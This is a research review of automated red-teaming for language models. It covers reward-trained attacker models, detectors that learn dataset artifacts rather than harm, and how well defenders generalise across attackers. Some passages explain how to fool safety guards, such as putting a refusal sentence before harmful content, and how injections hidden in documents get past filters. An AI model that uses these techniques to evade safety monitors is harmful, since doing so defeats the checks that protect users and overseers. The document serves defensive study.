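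Tava thinks the narrowing starts between the judge's verdict and the attacker's next batch. Successful attacks were more alike than the attacker's output as a whole at all 72 attacker updates of the three earlier runs, including the first, although those updates aren't independent. Some patterns also had a lasting advantage. During the first 12 updates, an attack was 13 or 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks if its nearest neighbour in the previous batch had succeeded, whether or not the defender was learning.

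The clearest pattern is in how the attacks began. With the learning defender, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks between updates 7 and 11, and in 83% to 88% over the last four updates. Late in the run, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The attacker had therefore largely stopped producing attacks that worked about half the time, as we would expect from the GRPO formula. Between updates 17 and 21, attacks without the common opening had an average $A_i$ of −0.12 to −0.18.

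The attacks also became more alike across goals. The average distance between attacks on different goals fell from 0.232 to 0.136 with the learning defender and to 0.124 with the frozen one. This probably matters more to the defender than similarity within a goal, because a form that recurs across goals can be a general sign of an attack. But attacks on the same goal shared few three-word sequences both before and after training, so the attacker wasn't copying itself word for word.

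Tava ruled out two other explanations for the narrowing. Each update used a random selection of at most 512 attacks, but the selected attacks were about as varied as the rest. Large, unstable updates can't be the main cause either, because the attacker that learned in smaller steps also narrowed. Length again accounted for part of the decline.

The evidence that the reward reduces variety is still circumstantial. Tava didn't change the reward to see whether variety recovered, or measure whether an update makes the attacks it rewards more probable. In the three earlier runs, the kinds of attack that were over-represented among successes didn't reliably become more common in the next batch (the correlations were 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). Some patterns may succeed more often because the defender is weak against them, or because the judge counts them as successes too readily. If the judge is at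 fault, the attacker is partly learning to exploit its errors, and the defender then trains on attacks that matter less than they seem to.

### Two remedies that changed little

Tava set out to reproduce a finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose attackers had settled on a few framings. Almost all the samples they inspected from one attacker presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

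In their setup, unlike in Tava's, part of the attacker's reward depends on how well each prompt follows a written strategy, which could encourage such uniformity. But Tava's attacker also drifted towards fiction, without a strategy to follow. Both studies used Qwen2.5-14B and AdvBench goals, so the drift towards fiction may be specific to that model or those goals. The narrowing seems less likely to be specific to them, since the arithmetic above applies to any attacker with the same kind of reward.

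Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the attacker's word choices unpredictable. One adds a bonus to the training objective when the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of an attack become too predictable. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation, rescales how much each token contributes to an update so that overall unpredictability stays level. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1, one with neither method and one with each.

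The bonus raised the average distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered the attack success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A larger bonus made the attacker's text incoherent. The rescaling left distance at 0.30 and success almost unchanged at 83.8%. With the bonus, the attacker used documentaries, screenplays, training courses and security consultants as well as thrillers, but all of these place a harmful request inside a respectable scenario. A method that acts on individual words has no mechanism for distinguishing a new strategy from a new setting for the old one.

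They conclude that the signal for variety has to be based on strategies, and propose rewarding the attacker for strategies that earlier attacks didn't use. They also suggest giving the attacker several sets of instructions or training it against several defenders, but they tested none of these ideas.

### The attacker's own prose

Even an attacker that used many strategies would write all of them in its own prose, and research on detecting machine-written text suggests that a defender could easily recognise it. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, had language models produce new versions of human-written scientific abstracts with the same content, so that classifiers couldn't rely on differences in topic. Small classifiers trained on one model's text could tell that model's writing from human writing almost perfectly, even from a single sentence. The researchers often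 couldn't tell the two apart by reading.

These cues don't carry over well from one model to another. A classifier trained on abstracts by Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of those by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Instructions about style can also change the cues. Ren and colleagues used an AI agent to look for a rewriting prompt that would fool Pangram, a commercial detector, and its detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. A new classifier given examples of the rewritten text could still tell it from human writing, so the text still had a recognisable style, though a different one.

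A defender that relied on cues like these could therefore fail against another model, and even against the attacker it was trained on if that attacker's instructions changed. Replacing human-written harmless prompts with machine-written ones might not remove the cue. Ren and colleagues' ordinary and rewritten machine texts could also be told apart, so a defender could learn to distinguish the attacker from the model that wrote the harmless prompts.

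Jailbreaks differ a lot from scientific abstracts. They vary more in form, and the reward can pull an attacker model away from its usual prose. Direct comparisons between the style of human-written and machine-written attacks seem scarce. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) offers a method that could be used to make them. It places texts on stylistic dimensions that linguists have long used, then divides the average difference between human and machine text by a measure of how much human texts normally differ from one another. Applied to attacks, this would show whether an attacker model differs from human attackers by more than they differ among themselves. The method also counts machine text that is much more uniform than human text as a failure to imitate people, so it would detect a narrowing of the attacker model's style.

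### Patterns in the list of goals

Both Tava and Bullwinkel and colleagues drew their harmful requests from AdvBench, so any regularities in that list were there before the attacker wrote anything. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used collection. They work at Labelbox, which sells training data and so has some interest in showing that free data sets are poor.

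The audit found that openly incriminating words and phrases dominate the two lists. Some are incriminating on their own, such as "steal confidential information" or "commit identity theft". Others become incriminating next to a harmful request, such as "without getting caught" or "step-by-step instructions". Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely use such language because it is likely to trigger a refusal. When the researchers removed it from the requests but kept the intent, the models they tested complied far more often.

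Many of the requests are also nearly the same. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests have a near-copy elsewhere in the list. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school maths problems from the GSM8K data set. HarmBench has fewer duplicates, with 16% of its requests duplicated at 0.85 against 3.5% of the maths problems. The comparison is a little unfair to the safety lists, because short commands to do something illegal will resemble each other more than maths word problems do. But that can't account for the 11% of AdvBench's requests that are almost identical to another even at 0.99.

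The repetition in AdvBench weakens the results on held-out goals. If Tava divided AdvBench at random, some of the 26 test goals probably closely resemble some of the 96 training goals, so the attacker's high success on them may partly reflect practice on nearly the same requests. The defender also trains on fewer distinct harms than the number of goals suggests. It could learn to treat "without getting caught" as a sign of an attack, at least where the attacker leaves the phrase in.

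### What a narrow attacker means for the defender

An attacker that uses only a few kinds of attack gives the defender little practice against others. In Tava's follow-up, the share of successful attacks in the defender's training that used hypothetical or fictional framings rose from 16% to 56% over the first six rounds. The harmless training prompts were ordinary instructions, so refusing anything framed as fiction would have helped the defender in training.

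The defender doesn't appear to have learned the shortcut, or at least not strongly. Over the last four attacker updates, 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attacks succeeded against the learning defender, about the same as against the frozen one (51% to 67%). Most of the test attacks from that stage used hypothetical or fictional frames, so a defender that refused fiction would have stopped many of them. The defender also refused at most one more of the 56 harmless prompts than before. By then it had moved towards refusal on nearly all of its own training examples, but this shift was too weak or too specific to protect it from new attacks. Each defender update was only about 12 small steps, so longer training might have taught it the shortcut, or taught it to recognise what the requests were for.

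Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their defender until the attacker stopped improving, and warn that further training risks fitting the defender to the attacker's few strategies. They suggest that the lack of variety in the training attacks may explain why the defender remained weak against DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a set of jailbreaks collected from real use. This is plausible, but they didn't train a second defender against a more varied attacker, so the DAN prompts might instead be harder to defend against.

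Even if an attacker's attacks are narrow by the end of training, the defender may have trained on more varied ones earlier. In two of Tava's first three runs, the early attacks were more varied than the untrained attacker's, and the defender trained on some of them. Whether it retains what it learned from them is unknown.

A more basic limitation of variety measures is that they compare attacks only with each other, not with harmless prompts. A very varied set of attacks can still share a feature that harmless prompts lack, such as a long preamble before the request.

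## Do attack detectors recognise harm or surface form?

Tava's defender trained on attacks that increasingly used fiction, yet it doesn't seem to have learned to refuse fiction. Detectors are easier to examine than that defender because they only label text as safe or unsafe. Some detectors, called guard models, read the text of a prompt or reply. Others, called probes, are small classifiers that developers train on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. Probes take very little extra compute because the model produces those activations anyway. They also seem promising because a model that can explain why a request is dangerous presumably represents the danger internally.

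### Prompts with the harm taken out

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes find that representation. They trained each probe, a simple classifier, to separate malicious prompts from benign ones using the model's final-layer activations at the prompt's last token. The malicious prompts came from one public list, such as AdvBench or HarmBench, and the benign ones from another, such as Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-back prompts from the same lists, as in earlier research.

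A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences did nearly as well, scoring between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. So the lists differ so much in vocabulary that a high score is weak evidence that a probe has found harm.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something innocent, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, four malicious lists and two benign ones, the probes' accuracy was 98.6% to 100% on the original data, but they flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites as malicious.

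The researchers traced these errors to two kinds of pattern, instruction phrasing and trigger words. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites so that they no longer followed the wording of the malicious lists, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The evidence for trigger words comes from the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process, on which the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

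The probes could have recovered after paraphrasing without recognising harmless content, because a probe that calls everything benign unless it resembles the training attacks would recover too. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that these probes behave that way. After training on Alpaca and one of two other malicious lists, they caught at most 31% of HarmBench and 43% of AdvBench, and in some cases almost nothing, but correctly passed 79% to 95% of the ordinary instructions in another benign list. Together, the experiments come close to the four-cell test of harm against style, and the probes mostly followed style. The match isn't exact because the harmful prompts in a different style were separate requests, not rewrites of the same ones.

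Some of the harmless rewrites may also be close to nonsense, because GPT-4o's instructions asked for similar-sounding substitutes and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. The test also seems to have included rewrites of harmful prompts that the probe was trained on. HarmBench has 400 prompts, so a held-back fifth would be 80, and a score of 24.5% isn't possible on 80 prompts. A probe that had memorised the harmful originals would mislabel near-copies as harmful, which may have inflated the false alarms but can't explain the misses on unfamiliar lists.

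When Wang and colleagues asked the same language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use this understanding. However, they tested this on the original lists, where counting words also works well, and not on the rewrites. Fomin got less encouraging results using one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, as a judge. It caught 86% of openly harmful requests, but between 11% and 93% of injections hidden in other material, depending on how the question was worded. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

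### Leaving out a whole source

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tested detectors more systematically on prompts from unfamiliar sources. The benchmark combines 18 data sets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, harmful requests, hidden injections, attempts to extract a password, ordinary instructions and office emails. The main classifier is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

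The usual test, cross-validation, holds back a random fifth of the prompts at a time for testing and trains the classifier on the rest, so every data set appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds back a whole data set instead, repeating until each has been left out, so in each round the classifier is tested on a data set it was not trained on.

The table compares the two by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

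| Model that supplies the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the overestimate at 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded scores for the smallest model imply nearly 17. These figures are averages, and the overestimate varies widely between sources. With Llama's activations, accuracy on Mosscap, a collection of password-extraction attempts, was 99.5% when the classifier had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it hadn't. On SafeGuard, a mixed collection, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. InjecAgent contains injections hidden in the output of software tools, and the classifier caught 98.9% of them with Llama's activations but none with those of the smallest Qwen model.

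The composition of the benchmark explains why a classifier might learn to recognise sources. After Fomin merged two similar data sets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so in those eleven the source alone determines the label. Some sources also have obvious markers. Every Mosscap prompt came with the same system message about a secret password, and every attack in LLMail, a set of malicious emails, had the same subject-and-body layout. A classifier could label them all correctly without using anything the attacker wrote. But single-label data sets aren't the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five data sets that mix attacks with harmless prompts.

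The AUC gap may partly reflect how Fomin calculated it. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, a separately trained classifier scores each data set, and the overall AUC compares scores from all of them. If one classifier tends to score higher than another, the overall AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. The best cut-off between "safe" and "malicious" did vary widely, from 0.01 for some data sets to 0.73 for another. However, ranking within a single data set was sometimes poor too, with an AUC of only 0.655 on BIPIA, which hides injections in emails, code and tables.

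Some of the failures may also come from gaps in training coverage rather than shortcuts. Fomin ran a stricter test that left a whole category of attack out of training. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench was 71.1% when only one was left out and 44.6% when both were. A classifier trained only on jailbreaks and injections may have had no reason to learn that a plain request for a dangerous recipe is malicious.

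### Features that belong to one source

To look for artifacts directly, Fomin measured each feature's retention $r_j$, the smallest share of its weight that the feature keeps when training leaves out one data set. If leaving out one data set cuts a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.06, its retention is 0.03, so nearly all its importance came from that data set.

Single activations are hard to interpret, so Fomin applied the measure to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the activations into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name. Fomin counts a feature as dependent on particular data sets if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% for Llama and 44% for Gemma fell below this cut-off. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama it is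 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Six of the 14 features that Fomin counted for Llama were active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts, yet lost most of their weight when one data source was left out. One kept only 3% of its weight without jayavibhav, a data set of jailbreaks and injections. These six would have looked like sound evidence of an attack to anyone who only checked which features go with attacks across the pooled data.

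Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of 18 data sets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing, so the activations contain plenty of information about the source. It is less clear whether the attack classifier depends on this information. Removing the 14 suspect features changed AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

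Fomin also tried seven standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on its sources, and none closed the gap. Three weighted prompts by data set size or attack type, and each lowered accuracy on left-out data sets by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Balancing attacks and harmless prompts made almost no difference. Training the classifier against a second model that tried to predict the source added 0.4 points, and switching off the suspect features in Gemma added 0.7.

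The most informative attempt removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The effect varied widely between data sets, with accuracy rising 21.4 points on LLMail and falling 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin takes this as a sign that information about the source partly overlaps with information about attacks. We should expect this overlap if a data set is the only example of its kind. When all the malicious emails come from LLMail, "looks like LLMail" and "is a malicious email" describe the same prompts, and no reweighting of that data can separate them. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, though, so a better setting might have worked better.

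One detector did far better on unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which looks for prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. When its developers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, it caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families have the same aim, so they may share a real sign of it. But the harmless prompts in training and testing came from a single pool, so a detector that learned to recognise the pool and flag everything else would score just as well. Leave-one-dataset-out testing makes this shortcut harder because it also removes harmless sources. Fomin's classifier flagged 17% of the office emails in such a test, when it hadn't trained on any.

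Training a detector on material that also appears in the test can directly inflate its published scores. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured the overlap between a released injection detector's public training data and the benchmark on which it had scored well.

### Injections and their surroundings

For prompt injection, the surrounding conversation is another source of artifacts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that screen the tool outputs an AI agent reads. It found that position in the conversation and text length were enough for an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, without any information from the model.

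This shows only that the test is easy to pass, since a probe could score well using position and length or using better cues. Kale and Vishwanath therefore ran standard probes on the same conversations without the injection, and on harmless text formatted like an injection. Across six open models, the probes flagged 41% to 80% of the conversations without an injection and 92% to 98% of the harmless text. They had evidently learned to recognise much of the setting in which training injections appeared.

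Guard models that read only the text can fail in the opposite direction, missing an injection because the text around it is harmless. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released filters, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, with each threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The filters missed only 1% to 14% of jailbreaks, but 69% to 97% of document injections that diverted the model without harmful wording, for example by telling it to answer in emoji.

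Biswas tested the effects of an instruction's wording and its surrounding text separately. The ProtectAI filter gave harmlessly worded hijacking instructions an average attack score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Length didn't cause the drop, since an instruction scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent document and 0.600 when surrounded by the same amount of meaningless padding. Prompt-Guard 2 scored harmlessly worded instructions close to zero wherever they appeared.

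Biswas concludes that the filters respond to harmful content instead of to the structure of an injection, but the evidence is mixed. When the instructions stood alone, the larger Prompt-Guard 2 scored harmful wording higher than harmless wording (0.105 against 0.001), although both scores are low. The ProtectAI filter did the reverse, scoring harmless wording 0.52 and harmful wording 0.23. The safer conclusion is that these filters don't recognise when an instruction is out of place, which is what makes it an injection. They aren't simply too lenient either, since they flagged 13% to 46% of a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections.

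### A refusal that makes a harmful reply look safe

A guard model that checks replies can also learn a shortcut, which is to treat a refusal as safe because it is a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined the training data behind some widely used guard models. Developers of such data often have a safety-trained model write the safe replies to harmful prompts and a model without safety training write the harmful ones. The safety-trained model mostly refuses, so refusals and safe replies nearly coincide in the data. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts are refusals, and none of those is labelled harmful. In another dataset, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

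A reply can apologise, decline, and then give the dangerous instructions anyway. Feng and colleagues created such replies by adding only a sentence to the start of harmful ones. They used three refusals, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", and three neutral sentences for comparison, such as "The capital of France is Paris." The table gives the share of 282 harmful replies for which at least one of the three sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

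| Guard model | Training data | Refusal added | Neutral sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
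| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard-7B recognised only 67.4% of the harmful replies before a refusal was added, so adding one reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The full sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" reversed 21.4% of its verdicts, "I cannot" alone reversed 4.6%, and "fulfill your request" reversed none, so the effect didn't depend on a single word. Refusals in the middle or at the end of a reply also reversed verdicts. On a second test set, a refusal at the end reversed the guard's verdict on 59.4% of the harmful replies. So the guard does respond to meaning here, but it responds to whether the reply refuses rather than whether it does harm.

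Feng and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the training data, and results from guards trained on Aegis2 support this explanation. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe replies written by a language model, many of which offered other help, explained the danger or changed the subject instead of simply refusing. These guards were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to neutral sentences. However, the models being compared may differ in other ways too. Size also matters, since the smaller GuardReasoner was more easily fooled than the larger one trained on the same data. Training one model on WildGuardMix with and without harmful replies that contain refusals would test the explanation more directly.

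In ordinary use, an opening refusal is probably good evidence that a reply is safe. Relying on it becomes dangerous when someone can exploit it, for example by asking the model to begin with an apology and then answer anyway. Feng and colleagues inserted the refusals themselves, so their percentages measure how easily the guards can be fooled, not how often they are fooled in practice.

They also removed most of the effect without retraining, by finding the parts of each guard that contributed to the reversed verdicts and switching them off. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the parts they considered. Across seven guards, the average share of reversed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little change in how well the guards judged unaltered replies. This worked much better than Fomin's attempts to remove source information, probably because the researchers knew which shortcut they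 were looking for and had up to 300 examples of it for each guard. Someone who doesn't know what a detector relies on can't collect such examples.

### Whose style did the detectors learn?

None of these studies trained a detector on attacks from a single attacker model. Fomin's benchmark mixes different kinds of sources. *CourtGuard* (2025) notes that the LLMail attacks came from participants in a prompt-injection challenge. BIPIA and InjecAgent insert attack instructions into prepared emails, tables and tool outputs. WildJailbreak consists of prompts written by language models, while the office emails are real correspondence from Enron. The classifiers lost accuracy when human, template-based or machine-written sources were missing from training, so these results are evidence that detectors rely on the style of their sources in general, but not that machine-written attacks cause this more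 than human ones do.

Some of the artifacts came from researchers rather than attackers. Fomin added the shared system message in Mosscap, and the positions and lengths in Kale and Vishwanath's study come from how researchers build test conversations. Having many different people write the attacks wouldn't remove these artifacts.

The guard models are closest to the case of a single attacker, since one kind of language model wrote most of the safe replies and another kind wrote the harmful ones. But Feng and colleagues tested sensitivity to refusals, which are common to many safety-trained models. They didn't test whether a guard could also recognise a particular model's prose.

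The problem is still likely to be worse with one attacker. In the Microsoft set-up, the attacker writes every harmful prompt and none of the harmless ones, so a prompt's source determines its label throughout the training set, as it does in 11 of Fomin's 17 data sets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing couldn't reveal the problem, because leaving out the attacker's prompts would leave no attacks to train on.

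A language model used as a defender may have an advantage over a linear probe because it starts with some understanding of harm and doesn't have to learn it from the training labels alone. But it can still rely on shortcuts. A one-sentence refusal could change the verdicts of WildGuard and Llama Guard, which are both language models, although the larger versions of Llama Guard, GuardReasoner and Qwen3Guard were generally harder to fool than the smaller ones.

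## Does a defender trained against one attacker resist others?

Fomin could leave one source of attacks out of training because the benchmark had many. When a single attacker model wrote all the training attacks, the equivalent test needs a second attacker. Researchers often report the results in a cross-attack table. They train several copies of one defender, each on a different attacker's attacks, and then test every copy against every attacker. Each cell gives one attacker's success rate against one copy.

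Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. They collected 1,024 prompts from each of six generators, including their own, and had the defender, Google's small model Gemma-2b-it, write a refusal to each prompt. They then trained six copies of the defender, each on one generator's prompts and the matching refusals. The copy trained on prompts from the team's own generator resisted the other reward-trained generators best. None of the other copies could resist the team's generator, which the team attributes to the variety of its prompts.

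### How these generators look for variety

An attacker rewarded only for success does best by repeating its best prompt. One of the six generators produced near-identical prompts that worked on Gemma-2b-it 98% of the time but never worked on nine of ten other models.

Lee and colleagues' generator is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to write each prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to its reward $R(x)$:

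$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} R(x).$$

Suppose only four prompts were possible, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. An attacker that maximises reward could end up writing only one of the first two. A GFlowNet would write each of the first two 30% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. In practice, the reward combines the judge's harmfulness score for the defender's reply with a measure of how natural the prompt reads. As a second step, Lee and colleagues train a fresh copy of the attacker on all the successful prompts found so far, weighted equally.

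$Z$ is a sum over every possible prompt, so nobody can calculate it, and the 2024 method learns an estimate during training. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, argue that poor estimates make training unstable and push the attacker back towards a few prompts. They compare prompts in pairs instead, and minimise

$$\left[\log \frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2,$$

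in which $Z$ cancels out. If one prompt earns twice the reward of another, this loss is zero when the attacker writes it twice as often. The method skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the judge's scores are noisy. It also penalises prompts that contain very improbable words, because the judge sometimes scores gibberish as mildly harmful.

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) get varied attacks by periodically training the defender to refuse the attacks found so far, so those attacks stop earning rewards. After each update they restart the attacker from its original weights. They train the final defender on attacks from all the rounds.

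### Reading a cross-attack table

Kwon and colleagues tested Stable-GFlowNet on a small defender, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table below shows the percentage of 1,024 attacks that succeeded, averaged over three trials. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that other researchers had trained against several models.

| Attacks from | Untrained defender | Defender trained on GFlowNet | Defender trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Defender trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
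|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.75 | 4.69 | 19.86 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36 | 2.96 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55 | 22.53 | 56.25 | 0.75 |

Both GFlowNets almost always succeeded against the untrained defender, which is the baseline for each generator. Jailbreak-R1, which Kwon and colleagues didn't retrain for this defender, rarely succeeded.

Training the defender on the older GFlowNet's attacks reduced that generator's success rate from 93.75% to 4.69%. The defender also became more resistant to Stable-GFlowNet, whose success rate fell by about three quarters, from 92.55% to 22.53%. Testing only against the older GFlowNet would have made the defender look safer than it was.

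The defender trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks resisted both that attacker (0.75% of attacks succeeded) and the older one (0.03%). The 0.03% is a single success across all three trials combined.

The defender trained on Jailbreak-R1's attacks did worst against the other generators, but it also had the fewest distinct examples to learn from. Only about 75 of Jailbreak-R1's prompts worked on the untrained defender, and Kwon and colleagues duplicated the prompts in such small sets to reach around 900 examples. Its 56.25% may therefore reflect too few distinct examples as much as the wrong kind. Their results for a fourth generator, Rainbow Teaming, are hard to use because the paper gives that generator's success rate on the untrained defender as 66% in one place and as 38 prompts out of 1,024 in another.

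The older GFlowNet's training set was very repetitive. Its 1,024 prompts used a vocabulary of about 78 words, compared with about 1,500 for Stable-GFlowNet. However, Kwon and colleagues describe only the first step of the 2024 method, so their version may have been more repetitive than the original.

The low rates are limited evidence that the defender would resist other attackers, for two reasons. Both GFlowNets start from the same language model and the same example prompts, so they may write in similar ways. A defender that had learned those patterns would resist both and could still fail against a person. The near-zero rates could also come partly from general caution. Kwon and colleagues checked the trained defenders with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and accuracy barely changed (60.4% before training and 60.2% after). But a defender that refused every oddly worded harmless request could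 still do as well on that exam.

Yun and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Attacks from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender trained on Active Attacks. They describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the 31.28% is more informative than the ratio, because 0.07% is less than one prompt in 1,024 and a couple of extra successes would have made the ratio much smaller.

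The examples from Yun and colleagues suggest that the older generator had settled on one wording and one topic. Three of its prompts begin with "Research methods to" and ask how to find where somebody lives. Prompts from Active Attacks ask about violence and prejudice as well as home addresses. Yun and colleagues also found that prompts could score as varied on embedding distance, the measure Tava used, while staying within a few categories of harm.

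### Attack collections from elsewhere

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their co-trained defenders on collections of attacks that no generator in the experiment had written. They trained on harmful requests from AdvBench and tested on HarmBench, jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, the DAN prompts from real use, and WildGuardTest, a test set for guard models. The defender was always Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew harmful content, as judged by the classifier recommended for each collection.

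| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| Liu and colleagues (one model in both roles) | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
| Non-cooperative games (two models) | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, smaller attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, larger attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

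Bullwinkel and colleagues took the first three rows from the paper on non-cooperative games without rerunning those defenders, so small differences between methods mean little.

Training against the larger attacker transferred well to some collections, removing 93% of the failures on WildGuardTest and 75% on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but it removed only 39% on DAN. The untrained defender failed less than half as often on DAN as on WildJailbreak, so DAN was not an especially strong attack to begin with.

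The defender from the non-cooperative games started from the same base model and did much better on DAN, at 10.3%. General caution doesn't clearly explain this advantage, because that defender complied with fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest than the defender trained against the larger attacker did (81.2% vs. 93.6%), but with more of those in WildJailbreak (94.4% vs. 88.8%).

Training against a stronger attacker doesn't seem to fix the problem with DAN. Moving from the smaller attacker to the larger one lowered the failure rate by more than ten points on WildJailbreak but by less than two on DAN. The DAN difference could easily be chance, because the DAN rate had a standard deviation of 5.8 points when Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated a shorter version of the training three times. This pattern fits their suggestion that the defender was unprepared for other jailbreaks because the attacker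 used few strategies.

### The same request in other words

A new attacker usually changes both what it asks for and how it asks. Rewording a request that the model already refuses mostly changes the wording. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, did this with the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. They made about 1,000 rewordings of each request in each of two ways:

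- GPT-4o paraphrased the request.
- A model without safety training answered the request up to 100 times, and GPT-4o then wrote ten questions that would lead to each answer.

Neither method involved instructions to get past a model's defences, and neither used feedback from the model under attack.

GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests, but at least one paraphrase worked for 67 of them, and at least one question written from an answer worked for 89. Repeating each original request 100 times, with some randomness in the replies, got a harmful answer for only three of them, so the wording mattered, not just the number of attempts.

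These percentages make the problem look larger than it is, because they count a request as broken if even one of its 1,000 rewordings works. On average, about 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases worked, and about 36 of the 1,000 questions written from answers. GPT-4o refused, or answered safely, around 96% to 98% of the rewordings. The summary published with Addepalli (2025), a talk about the study titled *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, gives GPT-4o's compliance rate as over 90% of reworded requests, which mixes up the two measures. In the talk, Addepalli concludes that safety training does generalise "partly, but not completely", which fits the data better.

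There still seems to be a gap between the original requests and the paraphrases. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 72B all refused every original request. If they had failed on the originals as often as on the paraphrases, we would expect about six failures in total. The older models in the study showed no consistent gap. Mistral 7B, for example, gave harmful answers to 35% of the originals and about 36% of the paraphrases.

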